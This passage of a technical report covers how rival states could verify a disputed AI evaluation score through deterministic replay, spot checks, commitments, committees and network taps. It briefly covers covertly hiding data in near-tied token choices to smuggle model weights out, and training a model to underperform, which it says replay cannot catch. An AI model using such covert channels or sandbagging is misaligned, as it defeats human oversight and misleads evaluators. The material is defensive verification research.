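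In September 2026, Qin and colleagues compared their engine, Vosti, with newer versions of vLLM and SGLang on a single H200 NVL. They simulated four simultaneous sessions with an AI agent. Each session began with a 16,000-token prompt, and the model wrote 768 tokens in each of six turns. Vosti finished these sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both programs.

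Whether Vosti or vLLM's batch-invariant modes are faster depends on the kind of test. Vosti generated tokens (decode) 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast but processed prompts (prefill) more slowly, partly because its smaller tiles suit decode and vLLM's larger ones suit prefill. Decode took more than 90% of Vosti's time in the simulated sessions. A multiple-choice test with long questions and one-letter answers would spend most of its time in prefill, where vLLM is faster.

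The 62% and 34% slowdowns are out of date, since both describe software from September 2025. Gond's tests also used an SGLang version from that period. Developers have since claimed much smaller slowdowns for their own systems. *DeepSeek-V4* calls the overhead of its batch-invariant kernels minimal, and Xin and colleagues say that Detent runs at close to ordinary speed. vLLM's documentation still warns that its batch-invariant mode may be slower than the default and lists speed among the planned improvements.

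The slowdowns above were all measured on models small enough for one GPU, so they don't show how much frontier models would slow down. A model spread over many GPUs also needs a fixed-order all-reduce, which can be slower. Mixture-of-experts models divide a batch into small groups of tokens, for which a fixed tile size can be wasteful. But the larger matrices in a big model give the GPU's cores more tiles to work on, which reduces the need to split sums. DeepSeek's claim for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters suggests that a developer can keep the slowdown small by writing its own kernels. Other developers would need to measure the slowdown on their own models.

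Even a large slowdown may matter little for one evaluation. If each answer in the 1,000-item test has 300 tokens, the model has to generate 300,000 tokens. With 11 simultaneous requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode and about 415 in deterministic mode. At those speeds, the test would take a little over 5 minutes in ordinary mode and about 12 minutes in deterministic mode. However, a company that served all its customers in deterministic mode would need more than twice as many GPUs.

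### Rechecking tokens instead of slowing every step

LLM-42 avoids most of the slowdown by generating tokens with ordinary kernels and then rechecking them in passes of a fixed shape. Each pass has to read the model's weights from memory however few tokens it checks, so small checks are inefficient. On an H100, the checking time per token fell from as much as 0.75 milliseconds in the smallest checks to 0.05 milliseconds in checks of 512 tokens. But larger checks waste more work when a token turns out to be wrong. The server had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

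LLM-42 is most useful when few requests need repeatable answers. With one such request among 11, it generated 911 tokens per second, compared with the ordinary speed of 931. When every answer had to be repeatable, as would be the case on an evaluator's private server, LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. It regenerated at most 11% of the tokens. Gond and colleagues confirmed that the outputs were correct on up to four GPUs but measured speed only with the 8-billion-parameter model.

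MarginGate reduces the work further by rechecking a step only if the gap between the top two logits is below a threshold. If rounding moves every logit by at most ε, the gap between two logits can change by at most 2ε, so a token that leads by more than 2ε stays on top. If a recheck changes the token, MarginGate also replaces that step's entry in the KV cache. *MarginGate* reports that, across five models and three benchmarks, a change in batch size altered the next token at only 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, not counting steps after the texts had diverged.

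The researchers chose the threshold by testing several values on mathematics problems. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how the cost rises with the threshold:

| Threshold | Steps rechecked | Answers that matched in full | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1% | 97.5% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 98.3% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 98.3% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 100% | 29.0% |

At a match rate of 98.3%, about 17 honest transcripts in a 1,000-item test would look altered, so an operator would need the highest of these thresholds.

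The next table compares the two methods on an A6000 GPU with a batch size of 8. For each model, it uses the lowest tested threshold at which every answer matched.

| Model | Extra time with LLM-42 | Extra time with MarginGate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.9% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.5% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72.0% | 84.5% |

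MarginGate was slower than LLM-42 on the last model, a reasoning model with so many near ties that MarginGate had to recheck half of all steps. Larger batches also increased the overhead. At a batch size of 64 on Llama-3.1-8B, the overhead was 74% for MarginGate and 107% for LLM-42. The prototype's overhead is probably higher than MarginGate requires, because the serving software doesn't let it replace a single cache entry, so it has to restart the answer from the corrected point.

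In the same tests, the Thinking Machines kernels more than doubled the running time. A method that reduces rounding differences by computing a model's linear layers at higher precision made Llama-3.1-8B take 4.5 times as long.

MarginGate's threshold doesn't guarantee identical answers. The largest measured logit shift for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.91, so a threshold of 1.81 should be enough. But some answers still differed at a threshold of 2, so larger shifts must sometimes occur. A threshold that worked on the test problems could fail on a new question, and the operator would then have to explain the mismatch. LLM-42 avoids this weakness by rechecking every generated token. It also works with random sampling, whereas the MarginGate experiments covered only greedy decoding.

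### Storing the record

The run-specific parts of the replay record take up little space. The estimates below are for Llama-3.1-8B and assume that each of the 1,000 items has a 300-token prompt and a 300-token answer.

| Stored data | Size per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer tokens | 4 bytes per token | 2.4 MB |
| Seeds | 32 bytes per item | 0.03 MB |
| Detailed batch log | 12 bytes per request in each pass | 3.6 MB |
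| Activation fingerprints | 5 to 20 bytes per answer token | 1.5 to 6 MB |
| Hashes of the logits | 32 bytes per answer token | 9.6 MB |
| Complete logits | 512 kB per answer token | 154 GB |
| Complete KV cache | 131 kB per token | 79 GB |

The fingerprint sizes come from Karvonen and colleagues. The logits take up so much space because the model produces a 4-byte value for each of about 128,000 vocabulary entries. For each token, Llama-3.1-8B's KV cache stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 32 layers. Each key or value contains 128 two-byte numbers, so the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

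The operator can leave out the last two rows, because the checker will recompute both. The checker can use the hashes to tell whether the recomputed logits match the originals. The remaining rows total less than 22 megabytes. Even if a reasoning model wrote 30,000 tokens per answer, the total would be about 2 gigabytes.

The weights need far more space. Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes in BF16, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter. But one copy is enough for every test of the same model, and the developer may keep one anyway. In agent evaluations, saved working files can take up more space than the rest of the run's record. If each of 1,000 tasks changed 100 megabytes of files, saving one snapshot per task would add 100 gigabytes.

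### Checking by prefill

A checker who regenerates an answer token by token does about as much work as the operator did, but a single prefill pass over the finished answer takes less time. Karvonen and colleagues, citing a 2025 analysis by Erdil, say that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as decode. If the operator took 5 minutes to generate the answers, the checker might need 1 to 2 minutes.

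Gond and colleagues give a much larger advantage of 10 to 100 times. The two estimates can both be right, because the advantage depends on how many requests share a decode pass. If one request runs alone, the GPU reads all the weights 300 times to write 300 tokens, but only once to check them in prefill. If 100 requests share each decode pass, those 300 readings serve 100 answers, or three readings per answer, so prefill saves much less.

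An exact check can use this shortcut only where prefill and decode match bit for bit, because otherwise an honestly reported answer could fail the check. Where they don't match, the checker has to repeat decode one step at a time or accept an approximate comparison. Batch-invariant kernels at least let the checker decode many disputed answers together.

LLM-42 may offer another way to check answers faster. Its prefill and decode don't match, but every token it releases after the first comes from a fixed-shape recheck. A checker should therefore be able to repeat only those rechecks, feeding in the recorded answer 32 or 64 tokens at a time. Gond and colleagues designed the method for serving text, so a checker would have to test this use first.

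Cryptography can in principle let a checker verify a result without running the model. The operator produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing private data such as the weights. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token to produce such a proof for Llama-2-7B, an older model. At that rate, proving 300,000 tokens one after another would take about 25 years.

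### Spot checks

A checker can save more time by replaying only a random sample of the items. Suppose that somebody altered m of the N items in a test, and the checker replays n of them. The first item is unaltered with probability (N − m)/N. If it is, N − 1 items remain, of which N − m − 1 are unaltered, and so on. The probability that the checker misses every altered item is therefore

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

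If the sample is a small part of the test, this is close to (1 − m/N)^n. To find at least one altered item with 95% probability, the checker needs a sample of about

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m/N)

which is roughly 3N/m when m is small compared with N. In the disputed test, 50 of 1,000 items were altered, so each replay has a 95% chance of picking an unaltered one. The chance that 59 replays all miss is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The exact product gives 4.4%, because the checker never picks the same item twice, and 57 replays would be enough.

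The required sample grows quickly as the skew gets smaller. These figures use the exact product.

| Altered items out of 1,000 | Change in the score | Replays for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 points | 29 |
| 50 | 5 points | 57 |
| 20 | 2 points | 138 |
| 10 | 1 point | 258 |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 450 |
| 1 | 0.1 points | 950 |

The number of replays needed depends much more on the share of items somebody altered than on the total number of items. If 5% of a 100,000-item test were forged, replaying 59 items chosen at random would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one forgery.

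The checker should base the sample size on the smallest change that would matter. If an agreement required a score of at least 60% and the reported score was 62%, 21 forged answers could hide a failure, and the checker would need 132 replays to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

The checker can use a smaller sample if the accusation is specific. If someone is accused of inflating the score by turning wrong answers into right ones, any such forgeries must be among the 620 answers marked correct. If there are 50 forgeries, replaying 35 answers from that group is enough.

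The operator must not know the sample in advance, or it could forge only the items that won't be checked. It should first commit to every transcript, and the two parties can then draw the sample jointly, as they do the seed. They should also confirm beforehand that honest replays match, because even at the 0.86% mismatch rate in Verma's re-run, 59 replays of honest transcripts would have a 40% chance of producing at least one mismatch.

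Finding one forgery doesn't reveal how many there are, so the checker would normally go on to replay the whole test. A fault that affects every answer, such as the use of a compressed model, takes much less work to find because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, it will appear in whichever outputs the checker samples.

For an agent, replaying a few random steps from each task doesn't save work. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks contains 200 model calls, and somebody altered one call in each of 50 tasks. Replaying 57 complete tasks takes 11,400 calls. Only 50 of the 200,000 individual calls are forged, so a checker who picked calls at random would have to replay about 11,600 to have the same chance of finding a forgery.

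### Paying before or after a dispute

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* proposes recording batches, but spot checks then save little computation because replaying one answer can mean replaying its whole batch. If the 1,000 items ran in 31 batches of about 32, a random sample of 59 items would fall in about 27 of those batches, and replaying them would take almost as much computation as replaying the whole test.

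Suppose an agent evaluation takes 1,000 GPU-hours with ordinary kernels. If batch-invariant kernels made it 34% slower, the operator would spend an extra 340 GPU-hours on the original run. The checker could then replay 57 of the 1,000 items by prefill in about 15 to 25 GPU-hours. If the operator recorded the batches instead, the original run would take no extra GPU-hours, but each check would take about 1,000. Recording the batches would therefore use less computing time overall unless more than about one evaluation in three were checked.

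If the slowdown were only 5%, batch-invariant kernels would use less computing time than recorded batches once somebody checked more than about one test in 20. Batch-invariant kernels also put most of the extra computing on the operator, whereas recorded batches put it on the checker. A state with few GPUs of the right type might be unable to challenge a result if it had to replay the whole test.

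## How rival states could carry out a challenge

A state that disputes the 62% score has no reason to accept the operator's word that a replay matched. The operator's state won't send its rival a copy of the model to check. The two sides need a procedure in which neither can change anything after learning what the other will check.

### The steps of a challenge

Suppose the developer's state runs the test, and a rival state (the challenger) may dispute the result. They could proceed as follows:

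1. Agree on the configuration. Before the test, the two states settle the model, questions, GPUs, software, settings and grading rules. They also agree on how many items the challenger may replay, how long it has to ask, and what happens after a mismatch. They replay some practice items to confirm that honest runs match.
2. Commit to the inputs. The operator publishes hashes of the weights and the rest of the configuration. The two sides then draw the master seed jointly.
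3. Run the test.
4. Commit to the record. The operator publishes the score and one hash that covers the replay records of all 1,000 items.
5. Pick the items. The challenger selects a random sample, such as the 57 items that give a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 forgeries.
6. Open the records. The operator supplies the records of those items to a closed facility, where both sides' equipment checks them against the published hash.
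7. Replay and compare. The facility runs the model again, compares the outputs bit by bit and repeats the grading.
8. Publish only the verdict. The facility reports that everything matched, or gives the numbers of the items that didn't.

The facility should also add up the grades in all 1,000 records, which needs no GPU. Otherwise the operator could keep accurate records but report a false total.

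The operator can use a Merkle tree to cover all the records with one hash. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. For 1,000 records this takes ten rounds. To prove that a record for item 417 is the original, the operator supplies that record and about ten other hashes, from which anyone can recompute the final one. The other 999 records stay private. Each record needs its own random number mixed in before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess a one-letter answer and check the guess against the hash.

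The order of the steps matters because each commitment blocks a different kind of cheating.

| Commitment | Deadline | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Before the seed is drawn | Training another model afterwards to produce the forged answers |
| Questions, software, settings and grading rules | Before the seed is drawn | Adjusting the prompts or the grading to suit the seed |
| Each side's secret number | Before either side reveals its number | Steering the master seed |
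| Records of all items, and the score | Before the challenger picks the sample | Repairing only the items that the challenger will check |

Suppose the operator forged 50 answers and learned which 57 items were in the sample before it committed to the records. About three of the forgeries would fall in the sample. The operator could restore the genuine answers to those three items, report 61.7% instead of 62%, and pass.

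If an inspectorate ran the test and the developer's state disputes the result, the steps are the same, but the developer's state commits to the weights and the inspectorate commits to everything else. The weights stay secret only if they never leave a facility that their owner guards. Both sides have to inspect the replay software and compare its hash with the agreed hash, because a doctored program could report a match every time.

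### EigenAI's receipts and committee

The blockchain company Eigen Labs has built a service that follows much of this procedure. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe it in *EigenAI* as a way to check the AI systems behind trading bots and prediction markets. A customer signs a request that fixes the software, GPU type, driver, sampling rule and seed. The operator runs the model, encrypts the request and the answer, and publishes them with a signed receipt that contains a hash of each. Anybody can then challenge the result for a set period before it becomes final.

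A full challenge goes to a committee, whose members have put up money as a guarantee of honest behaviour. Each member reruns the request inside secure hardware. The decryption key is split among several servers, which release their pieces only to hardware that proves it is running the approved program. If at least two-thirds of the committee get the same bytes as the operator, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses its deposit, and the majority's output replaces the disputed one.

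All of this depends on honest runs matching. The company's main test covered 1,000 prompts and 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 GPUs. It hashed the prompt, logits and tokens of each run together, and all the hashes matched. The paper also reports these comparisons:

| What changed | Outputs that matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same machine and GPU) | 100% |
| Number of GPUs | 100% |
| Machine, with the same type of GPU | 100% |
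| Batch size, by up to 20% | 100% |
| GPU type, from A100 to H100 | 0% |

The results still matched when the researchers ran other work on the GPUs to disturb the timing. Alves and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.8% for a complete model. These are a company's tests of its own product, and the paper doesn't name the model. A 20% change in batch size is also small compared with the changes on a busy server, where a request may run alone one moment and with 31 others the next. On different GPUs, the logits differed by only about 0.0000001, but any difference changes the hash, so the 0% match rate doesn't show how many of the texts differed.

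In these tests, some outputs failed to match because of faulty memory, and the company solved this by requiring error-correcting memory. In a dispute between states, a suspicious rival could mistake such a mismatch for evidence of forgery.

EigenAI relies on money to deter cheating. If a cheating operator would gain G when it succeeds and lose a deposit S when caught, and the chance of being caught is p, its expected gain is

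(1 − p) × G − p × S

Cheating is worthwhile on average only if the value of success times the chance of escaping detection exceeds the penalty times the chance of being caught. With 50 forgeries and a challenger who always replays 57 items, the chance of being caught is 95%, so success must be worth more than 19 times the penalty. If the challenger requests a replay after only one test in ten, that chance falls to 9.5%, and success need only be worth about a tenth of the penalty. But no one holds a deposit that a state would forfeit, so states would have to agree on some other penalty.

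The committee would also be hard to use in a treaty. The system protects the privacy of prompts and answers, but each committee member needs the weights to rerun the model, and a state wouldn't hand a secret model to a changing group of strangers. Neither rival would accept a two-thirds vote if it suspected the other of influencing the voters.

### ReplayAudit's sealed training records

Sealed records and random checks can also cover how a model was trained. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies them to fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for a customer. A dishonest company might skip some of the work or change the agreed settings, and the customer couldn't tell from the finished model.

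The company commits to a record of each training step and regularly saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume training from that point. At the end, it seals the records with a final hash. The auditor picks steps at random only after the records are sealed. Unlike the items in a test, each training step depends on the ones before it, so the auditor has to start from the nearest earlier checkpoint. If the company saves a checkpoint every five steps, the auditor checks step 35 by loading the checkpoint from step 30 and repeating steps 31 to 35.

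To test the system, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three violations: a false error measurement at step 19, a false figure for the change in weights at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and then rejected step 35, where the record gave a change of zero and the replay gave about 0.085. It stopped there, but separate checks of the other two steps caught those violations, and a run with no violations passed. The audit took about 145 seconds, and the training took 363 seconds.

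In other experiments, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every one matched to the last bit. Making this possible slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13.4% to 49.9%, depending on text length. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the deterministic kernels, while hashing and storage added less than 1%.

The auditor picks steps partly at random, with extra picks for steps that have unusual measurements in the company's own records. When the researchers tampered with the learning rate, which controls how strongly each step changes the weights, this method cut audit time by 49% in one setting and 67% in another. When they skipped updates instead, the measurements didn't look unusual, and the audit took 38% longer than with uniform picks. The researchers also used their knowledge of the violations to choose the sample sizes,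 which a real auditor couldn't do. A challenger in the disputed evaluation could likewise favour surprising answers, such as correct solutions to very hard questions, but some picks would still have to be uniformly random because an operator who expected this would forge the unsurprising answers.

In the full design, the random picks depend on both the sealed record and a number that an independent public service issues after the record is sealed. The researchers add that the company must not be able to choose among several seals after it sees that number. The same applies to an evaluation, because an operator that had sealed several records could wait for the random picks and then present whichever record would pass.

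ReplayAudit lets the auditor see the training data and the model's checkpoints, and it requires matching hardware and software. It is reasonable to give that access to a customer who paid for the training, but not to a rival state.

### Two sides, each with its own computers

Rival states also have to agree on whose computers run the replay. The challenger could worry that the operator's machines would report false matches, and the operator could worry that the challenger's machines would copy the weights. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side recompute the sampled work inside the operator's facility on hardware it trusts, and that the two sides compare results before anything leaves the facility.

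The full draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, calls for at least three small clusters, which might fit in three server racks. The operator's side trusts one, the challenger's side trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. The clusters come from different suppliers and connect to the outside only through monitored optical fibres. Simple glass splitters copy every input to all three clusters, and copy every output so that both sides can see what leaves. Both sides can inspect a splitter under a microscope, which they can't usefully do with a processor that has billions of transistors.

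A challenge can then end in four ways:

- All the clusters reproduce the recorded output, and the facility releases a short confirmation.
- The operator can't produce a record that fits its published hash. It has failed the challenge, whatever the reason.
- The clusters agree with one another but not with the recorded output. The operator may have forged the output or described the set-up wrongly, or there may have been a technical fault, so the two sides investigate.
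- The clusters disagree with one another. Nothing leaves the facility, and the two sides investigate the clusters.

Unlike EigenAI's vote, the last rule lets a single dissenting cluster block a verdict. This protects each side from being outvoted, but it also lets a dishonest side stop any replay that is going against it. A cluster could also leak secret information through deliberate disagreements, one bit at a time. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

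The trusted part of each cluster can be much simpler than a GPU. Cankaya suggests a small device that sends the prompt, settings and seed to an ordinary GPU but withholds the recorded output. The GPU computes an answer, and the device compares it with the record. If the operator had changed the recorded answer from B to C, nothing sent to a compromised GPU would indicate that it should return C. However, the faster method, which checks a finished answer in one prefill pass, gives the GPU that answer as input. The device would then have to withhold something else, such as the recorded hashes of the logits.

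The clusters' results can match bit for bit only if every cluster reproduces the original GPU's arithmetic. Each side could use GPUs of the original type without trusting them, or run an emulator like Cankaya's.

### Network taps

A challenger might still suspect that the operator wrote the whole record after the event. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would commit the operator to its data when the data enter or leave the data centre. The device would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, hash all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the other state. The operator would keep the data in case of a challenge.

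If inspectors sent their questions to a model from outside, each question and answer would pass through such a device. The other state would have the hashes within moments, before anyone had graded the test, so nobody could later edit a transcript unnoticed. The device couldn't detect an answer that the operator's software had changed inside the data centre, but a replay could. The device also couldn't detect that a program inside the data centre had run the test 20 times and released only the best run.

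Neither side has to trust the other's parts of the device. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the other state, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. The device also overwrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message. If the new values must be random, the two sides generate them jointly, much as they would a master seed.

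Exact replay is important to this design because inexact replay leaves room for hidden messages. If a checker has to tolerate rounding differences, an operator can choose among nearly tied tokens to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could smuggle out 40 megabits per second this way. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in under three days. Faking hardware failures would let the operator send only about a kilobit per day. These worst-case figures assume that the data centre only generates text, all of it under the cheater's control.

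Nobody has built the device yet. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would work only if guards and sensors ruled out every other way for data to leave the building, including radio signals and power lines.

### The trusted data centre in treaty proposals

Reports on verifying AI treaties generally assume that states would rerun disputed work in a data centre they all trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for "mutually trusted computing infrastructure", which it describes as "a tall order". It estimates that the vast majority of the methods it surveys need years of research before they can be used, but argues that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology.

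Two other reports from 2025 reach similar conclusions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. It lists building small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the unsolved engineering tasks. Until there is substantial progress on such tasks, Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the checks that rely on chips, network taps and sensors. Checks based on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these would work.

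In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose special monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and one "mutually verified" data centre for confidential computations. They judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

Cankaya thinks searching for a processor both sides trust is a mistake. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Three separately trusted clusters avoid that problem, but the two sides still need a building both can guard and a way to install each other's equipment without letting it leak secrets. Cankaya proposes this system in a working paper written partly to invite criticism.

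The estimates in these reports are for a much larger job than settling one disputed test. Baker and colleagues, for example, consider the oversight of thousands of chips over several months, including a search for hidden work. Replaying 57 answers from a declared test needs one room for perhaps a day. Two states could plausibly have such a room ready well before they could monitor each other's data centres, although a room for the largest models would need enough GPUs to run them.

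### The objection about the software stack

When Cankaya posted *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* on an online forum, one commenter objected that exact replay requires too much of the software. Every component has to behave repeatably, including the framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between GPUs, the autotuning and every custom kernel, because one exception breaks the match. Chip makers own much of the code, so users can't fix it, and any update can break repeatability. States would have to freeze all their software or keep retesting it indefinitely. The commenter expected this burden to fall on honest and dishonest work alike and drive both to unmonitored computers.

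Cankaya replied by pointing to the experiments on recorded batches, in which ordinary inference software was repeatable except where it used atomic adds. Developers also want repeatable results for their own training, and DeepSeek had already built repeatability into a leading model. The commenter accepted that repeatable inference was "less of a burden than I thought", but did not accept this for training. The commenter argued that repeatability isn't the default in training and that each step depends on the last, so an auditor can't easily check a sample.

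ReplayAudit, which appeared after Cankaya's paper, weakens the point about training. Its auditor checks samples by replaying from saved checkpoints, and the replays matched exactly. But it covers only a light form of fine-tuning on fairly small models, a much smaller task than training a leading model on thousands of GPUs.

The objection about updates is easy to answer for a single evaluation, because the operator can keep a copy of the software it used and update everything else. The objection about components is more serious. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang worked much better with one Llama model than with one Gemma model, so a general assurance that the software is deterministic isn't enough. The two states should therefore replay practice items on the exact configuration before the test begins.

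The commenter also warned that a cheater could hide among false alarms. If harmless faults cause frequent mismatches, inspectors will learn to ignore them, and a forged answer will look like one more fault. This risk is greatest where AI agents have to judge whether somebody used a model for a forbidden purpose. Comparing bits requires no such judgement, but it can also produce false alarms, as EigenAI's faulty memory showed. Cankaya's paper acknowledges that a mismatch doesn't reveal its cause, and leaves the design of an investigation to later work. A sensible first response to a mismatch would be to repeat the replay on another machine. If the second replay matches the record, the first replay machine was probably at fault. If both replays agree but differ from the record, the fault lies in the original run or its record.

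### Attested runs and zero-knowledge proofs

States could avoid replay if the original run came with its own proof. In Attestable Audits, a system built by Schnabl and colleagues, the secure hardware that runs the test also signs the result. Any overhead falls on the original run. The checker only has to verify a signature, which takes a fraction of a second, and the outputs don't need to be repeatable.

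Attestation requires both states to trust the company that made the hardware. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, or even its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. An attested result also loses its value if someone later extracts the signing key from the chip, because a forger could have produced the same signature. A sealed record is more durable because the two sides can replay it again on different machines.

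Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trust in any hardware, and the computation they need is falling. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites an early system that needed about an hour on 128 processor cores, and a terabyte of memory, for a model with only 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, proved a pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter Llama model in 803 seconds on one A100. A single pass can cover a whole finished answer. If each item in the disputed test needed one such proof, a sample of 57 would take about 13 hours on one GPU, and all 1,000 items would take a little over nine days.

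Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times larger, based on how zkLLM's proving time grew with model size. The sample would then need about five days on one GPU, or a few hours on 30. A state could afford that, but the estimate is for a model far larger than any the researchers tested. Most of these systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which a developer may want to keep secret.

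Zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the rounding problem either. They work with whole numbers, so zkLLM proves a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. This barely affects the model's quality, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it could change which one scores highest, and an honest answer would then fail the check. To prevent this, the proof would have to copy the GPU's rounding and order of addition, which Cankaya lists as an open problem.

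## What a matching replay proves and what it leaves open

Suppose the two states replay all 1,000 items of the disputed test and every bit matches. They then know that

recorded outputs = F(weights, inputs, software, settings, seeds)

where F is the computation on the agreed type of GPU, and the operator committed to everything in the brackets before the run. If they also repeat the grading, they know that the score of 62% follows from those outputs. If they replay only 57 items, they know this for those 57 and have statistical evidence about the rest.

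A matching replay does not show whether the operator ran the evaluation once or ran it ten times and kept the best result. It also does not show whether the questions were good, whether the answers showed everything the model can do, or whether anyone outside the test uses the same model.

| Way of skewing the result | Does replay catch it? | What else the parties need |
|---|---|---|
| Editing transcripts | Yes | A sample that includes an edited item |
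| Running another model or a compressed copy | Yes | The hash of the right weights |
| Misreporting a setting such as the temperature | Yes | Nothing |
| Choosing a convenient seed | Only with prior commitments | A jointly drawn seed |
| Discarding runs | Only with prior commitments | A fixed number of runs and fixed rules for repeats |
| Changing the prompts, grader or answer key | Only with prior commitments | Hashes of all three, and a chance for both sides to read them |
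| Inventing tool results | No, if the replay uses the stored results | A second run of the tools |
| Prompting weakly or withholding tools | No | Further tests with better prompts |
| Training on the test questions | No | Questions that the developer hasn't seen |
| Training the model to underperform | No | No reliable remedy exists |
| Deploying a different model | No | A link between the tested and deployed weights |
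| Giving both sides a faulty or rigged program | No | A second program by other people |

Replay catches edited transcripts and substituted models because the checker recomputes every token from the committed weights.

The hash of the weights only identifies a file. If the operator commits to a compressed copy and calls it the full model, every output will still match in the replay. Anyone can check an open model by hashing the published weights and comparing, but if the model is closed, somebody has to confirm that the hash belongs to the model in dispute.

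### Discarded runs

Suppose the model's true average on the 1,000 items is 62%. The operator runs the test ten times with fresh randomness, reports the best run and deletes the other nine. On average, this raises the score by about

1.54 × √((1 − ρ) × 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000)

The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Every run uses the same questions, so the only noise is the variation in a model's answers to a given question, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls prediction noise. The number ρ measures how closely the runs agree item by item. It is 0 if the model has an independent 62% chance of getting each item right in each run, and 1 if it always gets the same items right.

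With ρ = 0, the gain is 2.4 points, so the operator would report about 64.4%. Real models are more consistent. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs for each. On average, 79.7% of the problems passed in all five runs or failed in all five, and the median ρ was 0.744. At that value, reporting the best of ten runs gains 1.2 points. Across the models' range of ρ, from 0.59 to 0.95, the gain falls from 1.5 to 0.5 points. They used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably increase the gain.

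These figures assume that each item has a fixed chance of success and that results are independent across runs and items. A fault that affects many items at once breaks the independence assumption and gives the operator a wider range of scores to choose from. In an experiment with AI agents in *When the harness decides success* (2026), a run reached its 12-hour time limit because the model was responding slowly, so the rules required a repeat. The repeat was just as slow and also reached the limit, but the two runs scored 58.17 and 18.11. In another case, the researchers raised a budget after seeing a run's results and replaced that run, which changed the score from 71.43 to 18.06. The researchers disclosed all of this, but a dishonest operator would keep whichever run it preferred.

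If the server is deterministic and the parties draw the seed jointly, ten runs of a simple question-and-answer test give identical outputs, so nobody can choose a more favorable run. Such selection becomes possible again wherever the rules let something vary, such as by allowing a new seed after a crash.

An operator with ordinary kernels could also run the test under ten batch schedules, and each run would replay perfectly from its own batch log. Suppose any two schedules disagree on 20 to 50 grades, about as many as changed when Verma switched prefix caching on. If a change is as likely to raise a grade as to lower it, the best of the ten schedules would gain 0.5 to 0.8 points. An operator who chose a schedule separately for each item could gain more. Parties who rely on recorded batches should therefore fix the schedule in advance as well.

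They should also agree on how many runs count, which faults justify a repeat, and how to combine the results. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,116 results changed when the researchers ran an identical configuration twice. Their main analysis counts an item as correct only if the model got it right both times. That rule can lower a score but never raise it, so it would favour the developer in a test of dangerous abilities. Averaging the agreed runs avoids this bias.

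Operators can also select among prompts. According to *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), when researchers compare five equally good variants of a coding agent with a baseline, the best appears 2.4 points ahead on average through luck alone. With two variants, the lead is 1.2 points. An operator who can report the trial run keeps this lead, but it disappears if the operator commits to the winning variant and then runs it once with a newly drawn seed.

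### Skewed tests that replay perfectly

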